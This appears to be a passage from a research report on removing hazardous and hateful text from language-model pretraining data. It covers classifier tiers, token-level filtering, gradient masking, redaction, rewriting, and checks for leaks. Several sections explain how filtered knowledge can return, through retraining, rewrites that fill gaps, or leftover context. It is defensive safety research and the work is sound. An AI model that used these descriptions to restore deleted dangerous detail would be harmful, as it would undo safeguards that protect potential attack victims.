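In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 2,000 are hazardous. The first tier is a word list that catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents and flags 84,000 documents in total. The second tier is a classifier that catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents it reads and wrongly flags 3 percent of the harmless ones.

| Step | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
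|---|---|---|
| The corpus starts with | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| The word list flags | 1,960 | 82,040 |
| The second tier deletes | 1,862 | 2,461 |
| The corpus still contains | 138 | 995,539 |

The pipeline deletes 4,323 documents, less than half a percent of the corpus, and 43 percent of the deleted documents are hazardous. Of the 138 hazardous documents that remain, the word list missed 40 and the second tier cleared 98.

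Either tier alone would do worse than the two together. The word list alone would delete all 84,000 documents, more than 97 percent of them harmless. The classifier alone would miss only 100 hazardous documents, but at the same error rate it would delete 29,940 harmless ones, about twelve times as many as the two tiers together. That estimate is probably a little high, since text without any listed terms would probably be easier to classify.

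An ordinary filter would leave one copy of each of the 138 hazardous documents that the classifiers missed. In the hybrid pipeline, some of these could go to the rewriting model. In the worst case all of them do, and the model writes five versions of each with the technical detail intact. The corpus then holds 690 hazardous documents, only about 66 percent fewer than before filtering, even though the classifiers caught 93 percent of the originals.

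Documents with a high attitude score therefore need a lower deletion threshold. If one miss turns into five copies and the harm grows in proportion, L rises from 50B to 250B and the threshold falls from about 0.02 to 1/251, or about 0.004. B is also smaller for most of these documents, because losing a hateful rant matters less than losing a vaccine paper, and this lowers the threshold further.

A developer could also put an extra classifier tier in front of the rewriting model. If the rewriting queue resembles Mendu's toxic class, it would hold between 21,000 and 41,000 of the million documents. Even a classifier as expensive as Sonnet might be affordable for a queue that short, and a language model has to read each document anyway to rewrite it. Given Anthropic's result, the new tier should be able to delete more documents from the queue but not restore any that earlier tiers deleted.

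### Running the filter again

Another way to catch the misses is to repeat the whole process. Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes training a model on filtered data, using it to filter the corpus again, training a new model on the result, and so on. If each round removes a fixed fraction q of the remaining harmful text, a share of (1 − q)ⁿ is left after n rounds. Young suggests that progress might slow but still thinks a second round is worthwhile. If the first round removes 80 percent and the second removes half of what remains, they remove 90 percent in total. The paper is theoretical, and Young had no means of testing the proposal.

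In the invented corpus, a second round that caught 93 percent of the 138 remaining hazardous documents would leave about 10. Reaching that rate would require classifiers that make different mistakes from those in the first round. If the same classifiers ran again, the word list would miss the same 40 documents, which contain too few listed terms, and the second tier would probably clear the other 98 again.

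Models pretrained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity. This is evidence against Young's hope that a model trained on cleaner text would judge text better because harmful documents would look unusual to it. Young concedes that a model may need exposure to recognize subtle dual-use material, which the pipeline most needs to find. The simplest solution is for a developer to train a separate classifier on hazardous text and never release that classifier.

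Young also gives an upper bound on the share of useful documents lost to filtering, which is the share of harmful documents removed multiplied by the ratio of dual-use documents to useful ones. The bound holds only if the filter deletes dual-use documents at no higher a rate than other harmful documents, and never deletes a harmless one. The second condition fails in the invented corpus, where the harmless documents that the filter deletes by mistake outnumber the hazardous ones.

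Repeated filtering could make one weakness worse. Every tier scores documents one at a time, but Young points out that a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalog and a logistics tutorial might each pass review and still enable something dangerous together. After several rounds, most of the remaining risk would come from such combinations, because the filter would have removed everything that looks dangerous by itself. The rules could require the classifier to consider what else a reader might find in the corpus, but Young expects that to be much harder than judging a single page.

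## Should the deletion take whole documents, passages or single tokens?

In the invented magazine feature, one paragraph out of forty was hazardous. A filter that judges whole documents can only delete or keep the entire feature. Deleting it removes the pamphlet quotations that the rewriting model is supposed to put in context, and keeping it puts the court exhibit into the training data. The hybrid pipeline therefore has to cut inside documents, and the developer must decide whether to delete passages or single tokens.

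Ordinary web pages are mixed in the same way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford counted the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. About 23 percent of the documents had none, and in 37 percent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the collection, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would also delete the non-medical half, and it would leave in the medical sentences scattered through documents the classifier didn't flag.

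### Two ways to hide a token

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. As in their refusal experiment, they compared unfiltered text with text that had whole medical documents removed or individual medical tokens hidden.

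Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking ignores the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a token, on medical tokens, so the model gets no practice at producing them. The model still reads them as context, which keeps the sentence intact and helps it predict the harmless words that follow. But predicting those words well may require the model to learn something about the medical ones. The other method, which they call removal, replaces medical tokens with placeholders, so the model never sees them but has to learn from incomplete sentences.

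Rathi and Radford compared hiding tokens with deleting documents in models of 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods did equal damage to a model's predictions of medical text, hiding tokens did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times for token removal and about 30 times for document filtering. They measured how well each filtered model predicted medical research articles, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well:

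slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

As far as medicine was concerned, the model with token removal might as well have had one seven-thousandth of its training.

Larger models in the series were trained on proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text would, and the model with document filtering about as well as a 330-million-parameter one. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line past the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The gap between the two methods is therefore large, but its exact size is uncertain.

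The slowdown doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to restore, so Rathi and Radford also retrained the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Loss masking took 3 times as many as RMU, and token removal took 13 times as many. Undoing token removal therefore took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, a much smaller gap than between their 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns. Larger models needed less retraining relative to the compute spent on pretraining them.

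Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to near chance. When the models had to answer consumers' health questions in their own words, those with hidden tokens were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced accuracy less.

The filter also has to run from the beginning of pretraining. When Rathi and Radford began masking only after the first 40 percent of the run, filtering was about ten times less effective. Rewritten text seems to work better when added partway through training, which is how Sam and colleagues usually got their safest models. A developer could therefore delete the hazardous detail from the start and add much of the rewritten text later.

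### How a program labels single tokens

Nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical token, so Rathi and Radford labeled tokens automatically. They started with a sparse autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and a larger Claude model judged whether the description was medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical ones remained.

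A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features far more strongly than usual, since any single feature may respond too broadly. This step alone would mostly find technical nouns, such as "catheter" in "insert the catheter", and miss the rest of the instruction. The program therefore adds any neighboring token that activates even one medical feature, however weakly, and repeats this until no more tokens qualify.

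Neighboring tokens matter even more for hazardous technical detail. If a filter deleted only the names of materials and equipment from a technical passage, the order of the steps, the warnings about what goes wrong and the reasons for each choice would remain. A reader who guessed one name might then recover the others.

Running the sparse autoencoder on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may reveal whether the subject is medicine or computer security. The best version had 224 million parameters and reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues used as their second tier, reached 0.812 on the same task even though it is larger. The small model did better partly because half of its training text came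 from medical papers.

The document classifier scored higher still, at 0.941, but it made a worse filter. Judging whether a page is mainly medical is an easier task, and even when the classifier is right, deleting the page also removes harmless text.

Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document around it, then trained classifiers on these rough labels and used them to filter the corpus. These filters were only slightly worse than filters trained on token-level labels, although the difference grew with model size. This is encouraging for weapons detail, because specialists could mark hazardous sentences far more quickly than hazardous tokens.

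### Label errors and larger models

Even the best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped increasing shares of the labels and trained new models at each level. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less damage, presumably because filtering already had little effect.

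Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious threshold deletes 90 percent of the medical text and 5 percent of everything else, while an aggressive one deletes 99 percent and 40 percent. The aggressive filter then leaves a tenth as much medical text as the cautious one and 63 percent as much of the rest. Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds on models of up to 521 million parameters. With aggressive filters, larger models came closer to the ideal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. They explain that a large model learns more from each example, so it can pick up general abilities from the text that remains.

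The same efficiency may also help a large model learn more from the 1 percent of medical text that the filter misses, which could make filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this possibility and want tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. In models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as size increased.

Aggressive cutting also lowered performance across the board in their experiments, and the loss may be greater for developers who are running short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) tested filters that select for writing quality when compute is plentiful and data is scarce, and found that using no filter worked best. The paper didn't study dangerous knowledge, which a developer may want to remove even if performance suffers. But if even low-quality web text is useful to a large model, deleting thirty-nine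 harmless paragraphs to remove a harmful one is more wasteful than it looks.

### What medicine can't settle

Medicine is easier to pick out than the hazardous core, which shares its vocabulary with ordinary science, but even medicine has no obvious boundary. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. With token filtering, scores fell slightly on biology exam questions but not in other sciences or the humanities. Biology borders medicine as vaccine research borders the hazardous core, so the damage from deleting the core would probably concentrate in fields like vaccine research.

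Their classifier also identifies tokens about medicine, which aren't necessarily the tokens that make a model better at medicine. A page on statistics might improve a model's medical reasoning without containing any medical words. Finally, the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the models being trained, but a laboratory training its most capable model wouldn't have a better one to do the labeling.

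Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, actively suppresses a subject during pretraining, and can target either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens in them. Targeting only the tokens preserved more of the model's biology knowledge, but the finished model was easier to retrain on medicine. They think errors in the token labels may partly explain the easier retraining.

### Keeping the text and deleting part of the model

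Anyone filtering data must decide what to do with the passages the classifier is unsure of. Another approach is to train the model on those passages and remove the knowledge afterward. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) call their version selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. A gradient is the signal the optimizer uses to change each parameter.

Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. On text that the classifier confidently labels as the unwanted subject, they cancel the gradients everywhere except in the reserved part. On a sample of the text confidently labeled as something else, they switch the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. They train the whole model normally on all other text, including the uncertain cases.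 After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because, once the reserved part of the model has specialized in the unwanted subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes the parameters in that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish. In one run they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

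They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they also used a weak filter, which deleted the articles labeled as biology, and a strict filter, which also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the share of training compute that each method effectively wasted on each subject, estimated with the same kind of comparison with unfiltered models that Rathi and Radford used. The ideal method would have a high figure for biology and low figures for the other subjects.

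| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and did less harm to neighboring subjects than the strict filter, but it made general training about 5 percent less efficient. Retraining the gradient-masked model to the unfiltered model's level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weak one.

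Shilov and colleagues also argue that filters need to become more accurate as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning (planting harmful text in a training set) in which a roughly constant number of documents was enough to influence models of very different sizes. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, and are more direct evidence because they measured filtering itself. Neither team tested anything close to a frontier model. Shilov and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and they measured only how well the models predicted text.

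For the hybrid pipeline, gradient masking could supplement deletion but couldn't replace cutting inside documents. A whole article labeled as hazardous trains only the part of the model that the developer later erases, so its harmless paragraphs are lost too. The hateful passages would still need rewriting. Until the developer erases that part, anyone who stole the model would also get the hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues, like O'Brien, suggest offering vetted researchers a more knowledgeable version, which here would be the model before erasure. In their standard setup, though, that model was poor at biology. A looser setup made it much better at biology, but erasure then removed somewhat less of that knowledge.

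### Cutting out a passage

None of these experiments deleted whole passages, so the case for doing so rests on the rewriting step that follows. Suppose each of the feature's forty paragraphs has 100 words. Deleting the document loses 3,900 harmless words along with the exhibit paragraph. Deleting tokens might remove 60 words of that paragraph and leave 40, enough to outline the procedure. Deleting the paragraph removes all 100 words, and the other thirty-nine paragraphs still make sense.

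Deleting whole paragraphs matters because a language model then rewrites the remaining text. A model trained on text with holes can ignore the placeholders, but a model asked to turn a sentence with holes into fluent prose may fill them in. A specialist can also check whether a paragraph belongs to the core, but could hardly do so for scattered tokens.

Hazardous detail may run into the next paragraph, however. The developer could adapt the neighbor rule by using a strict threshold to find clearly hazardous sentences, then applying a looser one to the sentences beside them and continuing outward until no more qualify. This would delete some harmless sentences from a vaccine paper's methods section, but far fewer than deleting the whole paper would. If the same sentence has both hazardous and harmless uses, deletion cannot separate them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk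 Management* lists such closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems, as an open question for filtering.

The text around a gap can also reveal what was deleted. A heading may name the procedure, a caption may describe its result, and a later paragraph may explain why one step failed. The reference list may lead to the original source. Each might pass the classifier on its own and still help a reader reconstruct the deleted passage.

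People who redact private information face the same problem. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of how well systems find sensitive details in documents, separates items that are unsafe to share in any context, such as passwords, from items whose sensitivity depends on what surrounds them. The short forum reply that is dangerous only beside its question resembles the second kind.

*CC-OCR V2* (2026), a benchmark for reading scanned documents, masks sensitive regions and then excludes any document whose masked content is still recoverable from what remains. The pipeline could do the same by checking each document again after the cut and deleting all of it if the removed detail can still be recovered from the rest. That would remove a few whole documents, but only those in which a smaller cut had failed.

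Some developers already redact pretraining text, though for other purposes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, removed or redacted personal data that was unnecessary for training or undesirable on integrity grounds, along with sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. It also scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of its pretraining data. Reflection doesn't say which categories it redacted and which it removed whole, or how much text either step affected.

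Personal details are easier to redact than weapons details. An account number has a recognizable form, and a sentence usually still makes sense without it. A hazardous procedure may run for several paragraphs without any single item that identifies it as hazardous. Reflection describes no filter for weapons knowledge. Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. The test covers laboratory methods with possible dual use but excludes explicitly hazardous material.

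## How can the remaining text be rewritten without restoring what was deleted?

In the hybrid pipeline, a filter deletes the hazardous paragraph from a document, and a language model then rewrites the hateful or violent passages around it. Developers have tuned the model's prompts to preserve facts, which can lead it to restore the deleted detail, either from traces left elsewhere in the document or from what it had already learned.

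### How the SafeLM rewrites were made

Maini and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite text with a safety score of 1 to 3. They thought this model offered the best balance of speed, fluency and depth. For each text, a program chose one of their prompts at random. The paper mentions twelve prompts and prints seven, all of which ask for material aimed at middle-school students. The formats are a podcast episode, a textbook chapter, a script for a teacher to read aloud, a TED-style talk, a conversation between a parent and a child, a conversation between two friends, and a video for YouTube Kids.

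Most of the prompts require the model to keep the core ideas, reword anything harmful, and explain near each sensitive idea why it is sensitive. Every sentence must also be safe when read alone. That rule makes sense for hateful text, because a sentence repeating an insult can look like an endorsement when separated from the condemnation that follows. It helps much less with technical text, since every sentence in a dangerous procedure may be harmless by itself.

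### Prompts designed to prevent omissions

Maini and colleagues developed these prompts by trying to keep the model from omitting information. They first asked a larger Llama model to summarize a text while avoiding explicit details, but the results were too sanitized and often skipped critical information. A second prompt, which asked for an opening disclaimer, produced wordy text that still omitted key points. Results improved when they asked for a teacher's script and told the model to "retain as much knowledge as possible". They also had GPT-4o write ideal versions and asked it how to change the prompt so that the other models would omit less.

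This goal suited the lynching postcard, but each of these improvements would have made a rewritten passage on weapons more dangerous. The teacher's-script prompt does instruct the model to leave out harmful content at its discretion. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore have to decide whether each detail was essential or harmful. A panel of biosecurity experts split over this kind of decision when it considered the H5N1 papers.

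The rewriting methods in *Detoxification for LLM* and from Jiang and colleagues also aim to keep the original information.

SafeLM's refusal dialogues could also leak hazardous detail. The prompt that generates them asks for a user request that contains problematic elements of the original text. If the original were a weapons manual, the request might include a technical detail that the assistant then declines to discuss, but the detail would still be in the training data.

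Maini and colleagues checked their output by counting phrases such as "mass shooting" and "credit card fraud" before and after rewriting, and found that they became much rarer. But a calm, accurate explanation of a dangerous technique might contain none of these phrases, so the count can't show whether technical detail survived.

### Why deletion comes first

If a developer deletes the hazardous passages first, the model can follow an instruction to keep all the facts in the text it receives. A single prompt would have to ask the model to keep the history and drop the technical detail. Maini and colleagues first tried a prompt something like this, and the model dropped too much of everything.

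Filtering after rewriting would be harder than filtering before it, because the classifier would have to recognize the same detail in a podcast, a textbook and a chat between friends, often in a child's vocabulary. One hazardous document might also have become several by then, as in the earlier hypothetical example where 138 missed documents became 690.

The rewriting model should see only the redacted text, because the original or a list of specific details to avoid would reveal what was deleted. It also seems safer to join the text on either side of a deletion than to leave a marker that the model may try to fill. The prompt could forbid adding any fact that the redacted text doesn't contain. Nobody seems to have published a test of these proposals.

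### How the detail can come back

The rewriting model may supply the missing detail from its own knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the same family as SafeLM's rewriting model, on proxy knowledge. It scored 64.6 percent on the harder multiple-choice questions and 46.3 percent on the cloze questions, compared with about 43 and 36 percent for the model they trained on unfiltered data. If a developer filters a corpus and has such a model rewrite part of it, the rewriting model has more knowledge of the deleted subject than the new model would have gained without any filter.

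Some of SafeLM's prompts encourage the rewriting model to add material. The textbook prompt asks for definitions or examples, and the TED-style prompt asks for stories and metaphors. Even the rewritten postcard example adds a detail, since the child describes people hanging from trees and the original caption doesn't mention trees. That detail reveals nothing dangerous, but a model that adds details like this could also fill in a deleted step.

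The rewrite can also restore a deleted method from parts that survive in captions and neighboring paragraphs. A model asked for a clear lesson may combine those parts into one sentence, which would be easier to learn from than the scattered originals. Changing the format doesn't remove the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues generated lectures, articles and exams from dual-use biology papers, and counted these as containing proxy knowledge too.

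Finally, the added context may let a reader work out what was deleted. SafeLM's prompts require an explanation of why each sensitive idea is sensitive. For a hateful claim, the explanation might describe whom the claim hurt, but for a sentence about a failed attack, it might explain what would have made the attack succeed.

Using a rewriting model that doesn't know the hazardous material would prevent the first kind of leak. A developer could train one on filtered data, and it might not need to be very capable. For *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eleven setups of language models rewrite the same documents, then trained another model on each set of rewrites. The trained models learned facts roughly equally well from all the sets, and the best score came from the rewriter that knew least about the subjects. The study didn't cover rewriting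 hateful text, however, and a rewriter that doesn't know the material could still copy a leftover detail from the page.

### Why a warning doesn't cancel a leak

A warning beside a dangerous fact may not keep a model from absorbing it. The closest evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), in which researchers trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, then added clear signs that the documents were false. This weakened the models' belief in egregiously false facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models easily recognized the disclaimers when asked directly, but still absorbed many of the claims during training.

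A warning in a SafeLM-style rewrite would probably work even less well, because it labels an idea harmful without denying that it is true. The experiment is only indirect evidence, since it measured belief in invented facts and not the ability to use real ones, but it still gives developers no reason to count a disclaimer as a safeguard against learning.

Rewriting may even make a fact easier to learn. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which training on paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that as few as five varied versions were enough in those experiments.

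Lee and colleagues later found that paraphrasing helps mainly when each training step uses a small batch of text. With larger batches, the advantage shrank or reversed, which they think explains why another team found that paraphrases made learning worse. Pretraining uses large batches, so simple paraphrases of a leaked fact may do little to help a model learn it.

Changing the format had a stronger effect. Lee and colleagues took 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that their models hadn't seen, and had a language model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained existing models on different mixtures, each with the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows the results from the experiment closest to real pretraining, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and a large batch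 size. The test questions cover facts stated in the documents and conclusions that require combining those facts.

| Training text about the documents | Stated facts, correct | Inferred facts, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New formats only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

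The model trained only on the new formats, without the originals, answered the most questions correctly but was worse at completing sentences with the original wording. The new formats therefore seem to have helped it learn the content more than memorize the phrasing. The same effect would be harmful if the text described a hazardous procedure, because an attacker needs the content rather than the exact wording.

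The textbook and question-and-answer versions are close to the formats in SafeLM's prompts. The benefit was small in the 1-billion-parameter model, appeared at 7 billion and kept growing up to 32 billion. SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters, so a leak that did little harm there might do more in a larger model. But the gains were only a few points, even though Lee and colleagues repeated each document's content over 100 training steps, far more often than a model would normally encounter one leaked passage.

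*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large base model, credits much of the model's improvement on factual questions to rewritten versions of useful sources and to collection and filtering that missed less useful text. Longer training had not improved factual knowledge as much as the developers expected, and they concluded that a model needs to encounter a fact repeatedly. The same repetition would help a model learn a hazardous detail that leaked into several rewrites.

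### Why not replace the core with false information?

If a model might fill in the deleted text itself, a developer might prefer to replace that text with false information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea most directly, in misinformation experiments that mostly failed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the dual-use biology papers.

In the first version, which was meant to fool a non-expert, Claude kept common knowledge but changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and genes, sometimes inventing words. In the second, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information with high-school cell biology vocabulary, which made the text partly nonsense.

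Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone, and proxy scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the scores rose because the models became more familiar with biology vocabulary. If so, the higher scores may not mean that the models could give anyone more help. The researchers also suspect that the models didn't form coherent false beliefs because the details were changed one at a time, with no consistent false account behind them.

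Replacing the deleted detail with falsehoods might work better with a more careful design. An earlier proof of concept at Anthropic succeeded, and *Believe It or Not* shows that models can learn plausible falsehoods. But a developer would have to write consistent false claims about each deleted subject and keep them from affecting the model's answers on neighboring subjects, which students and doctors ask about. The model writing the falsehoods would also need access to the original passage, and any hazardous detail it left unchanged would remain in the training data.

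O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach to harmful requests in general, using the two models from Maini and colleagues that they had tested before. Claude rewrote answers to harmful requests so that they complied but gave wrong instructions, and the researchers trained the models on these answers. The training was largely ineffective against attacks. It seems better to replace the core with a short, true and general account of what happened, without the technical part, than with a false account.

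### A check for leaks

No published system appears to check rewritten text for deleted information in the way the pipeline needs. A developer could build such a check by combining parts that researchers have tried separately.

Before discarding a deleted passage, the pipeline would have a model write questions that the passage answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology abstracts for their open-book test. They asked Claude for questions that made sense without the paper, were hard for a non-expert and became trivial with the abstract. They also told it not to make the correct answer the longest one, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the public WMDP biology questions.

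Questions about stated facts would miss details that a reader has to infer. A developer could copy the method of Lee and colleagues, who used a language model to write both kinds of question from 36 documents. The model produced 6,435 sentence-completion questions about stated facts and 430 that required combining facts, and people checked 200 of each. The developer would need to store the questions as carefully as the deleted text, since a question and its answer can contain the same detail.

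Another model would then try to answer the questions with no text, with the rewritten document and with the original passage. The share of the deleted information that the rewrite gives back is roughly

(score with the rewrite − score with no text) / (score with the original − score with no text).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model answers 12 of 40 questions correctly with no text, 38 with the original and 14 with the rewrite. The rewrite restores 2 of the 26 correct answers that the original added, or about 8 percent. An average can hide the one answer that matters most, so the pipeline should also reject any rewrite that reveals a detail specialists have marked as critical. The test should cover the entire edited document, including paragraphs that the pipeline kept word for word.

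Choosing the model that answers the questions is difficult because a weak model may miss an inference that the model in training will later make, while a strong one may already know many of the answers. The developer can drop questions that the strong model answers without seeing the text, but too few may remain. The model must also be willing to answer, because a refusal would look like evidence that the text doesn't reveal the deleted detail.

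The pipeline would also run the hazardous-core classifier on the rewritten text. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built was trained on lectures, articles and exams, but not on conversations written for children. The classifier should judge a passage's meaning as well as its vocabulary, because a search for deleted phrases could miss a rewrite that restores the hazardous detail. Lee and colleagues found that their blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer texts contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, yet models learned the answers better from them.

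This second check matters most for passages that the filter missed. The pipeline only generates questions about passages it deleted, so only a classifier run on the rewriting model's output can catch a missed passage. This should preferably be a different classifier from the one used in the filter.

The pipeline should discard a document whose rewrite fails either check instead of rewriting it until a version passes. Suppose 100 rewrites leak and the checks catch 90. If the pipeline discards those 90, ten leaks get through. If it rewrites them and the new versions also leak, nine more get through, and after enough attempts nearly all of them will. Discarding the rest of a failed document loses some useful text about hatred or violence, but the corpus probably contains similar text elsewhere.

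## What does a misplaced boundary cost, and how could a developer detect it?

The checks on rewritten text catch mistakes in single documents. A developer can also set the boundary in the wrong place for the whole corpus, by deleting or rewriting too much or too little. Each mistake harms different people, most of whom have no say in where the boundary is set.

| Mistake | Who bears most of the cost | What the developer can do after release |
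|---|---|---|
| Deleting too little | People whom an attacker might harm | Screen or replace a hosted model; nothing for downloaded copies |
| Deleting too much | Patients, health workers, vaccine and defensive researchers | Train the missing science into a new version |
| Rewriting too much | Speakers of minority dialects, marginalized groups, anyone who relies on the historical record | Retrain on the original text, if the developer kept it |
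| Rewriting too little | People whom the abuse targets | Add safety training, which may wear off |

### Deleting too little

Many widely used pretraining filters don't look for dangerous knowledge. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two were trained classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They then ran three guardrails, models that normally screen chatbot conversations, on the sentences that no filter had flagged. Of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, 6.7 percent were in its indiscriminate weapons category. Llama Guard makes many mistakes, so few of these sentences may contain usable detail, but the four filters had no way of catching the ones that do.

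Missing a small amount of text could matter a lot if a model needs little text to learn a subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then retrained the models on medical papers. The largest, pretrained on about 21 billion tokens, needed only 100,000 tokens of retraining, about the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The same text would probably teach a model less if it were scattered through a pretraining corpus, so missing that much wouldn't necessarily undo a filter. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens, although those models were larger and the researchers measured how well they answered questions, not how well they predicted text.

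This mistake would harm the victims of an attack, who may never have used the model. A developer that hosts its own model can add screening or withdraw it. In announcing the results from O'Brien's team, the University of Oxford (2025) pointed out that nobody can recall an openly available model after its release. So the developer of a downloadable model has to find the missed text before publishing the weights.

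### Deleting too much

O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their keyword list. The sample includes "microcephaly", "virological surveillance", "immunosuppressive therapies" and the name of a common mosquito, *Aedes albopictus*. A health department's notice about the Zika virus could easily contain two of these, and the team's strongest filter deletes any document that does. The classifier tier might restore the notice, but a developer who skips that tier would lose the notice.

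Tests for collateral damage can miss this kind of loss. To see whether filtered models kept harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU, but left out its virology and medical genetics questions because those overlap with WMDP. This is a reasonable test of whether unrelated knowledge survived. But a broad filter is likely to do the most damage to doctors and vaccine researchers in virology, so a good score on college biology gives little information about what they lost.

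Filters for bad language can also remove medical information. In an audit by Stranisci and colleagues, one classifier flagged a sentence about how clinicians examine warts. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts need the information.

Deleting too much may also make a model refuse the wrong questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that refusal becomes more precise as a model retains more of the hazardous domain. A model that knows very little virology might therefore refuse a nurse's question about a vaccine because it can't tell the question from a dangerous one.

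This mistake is easier to repair. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a developer can train the filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still need substantial resources to do the same. Glarou and Jaggi's finding makes the claim about adversaries less certain, at least for small models, since 100,000 tokens of ordinary medical papers are easy to get. Good text about weapons might be much harder to get. In the meantime, people who need the missing science must wait for a new version or find another source.

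### Rewriting too much

The lynching postcard shows how much a well-meant rewrite can lose. The original caption gives the place and year, mentions three Black victims and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The part of the rewrite that Maini and colleagues print includes none of these facts, though some may appear in the rest of the conversation. A model trained only on the printed part would learn the moral lesson but not the facts of the event.

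Rewriting also makes different kinds of writing sound alike. SafeLM's prompts ask for middle-school material, so a diary, a sermon and a court transcript would all come out sounding like a lesson. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a trade-off in cleaning up toxic text in general, where aggressive controls can damage meaning and fluency while cautious ones can leave subtle toxicity.

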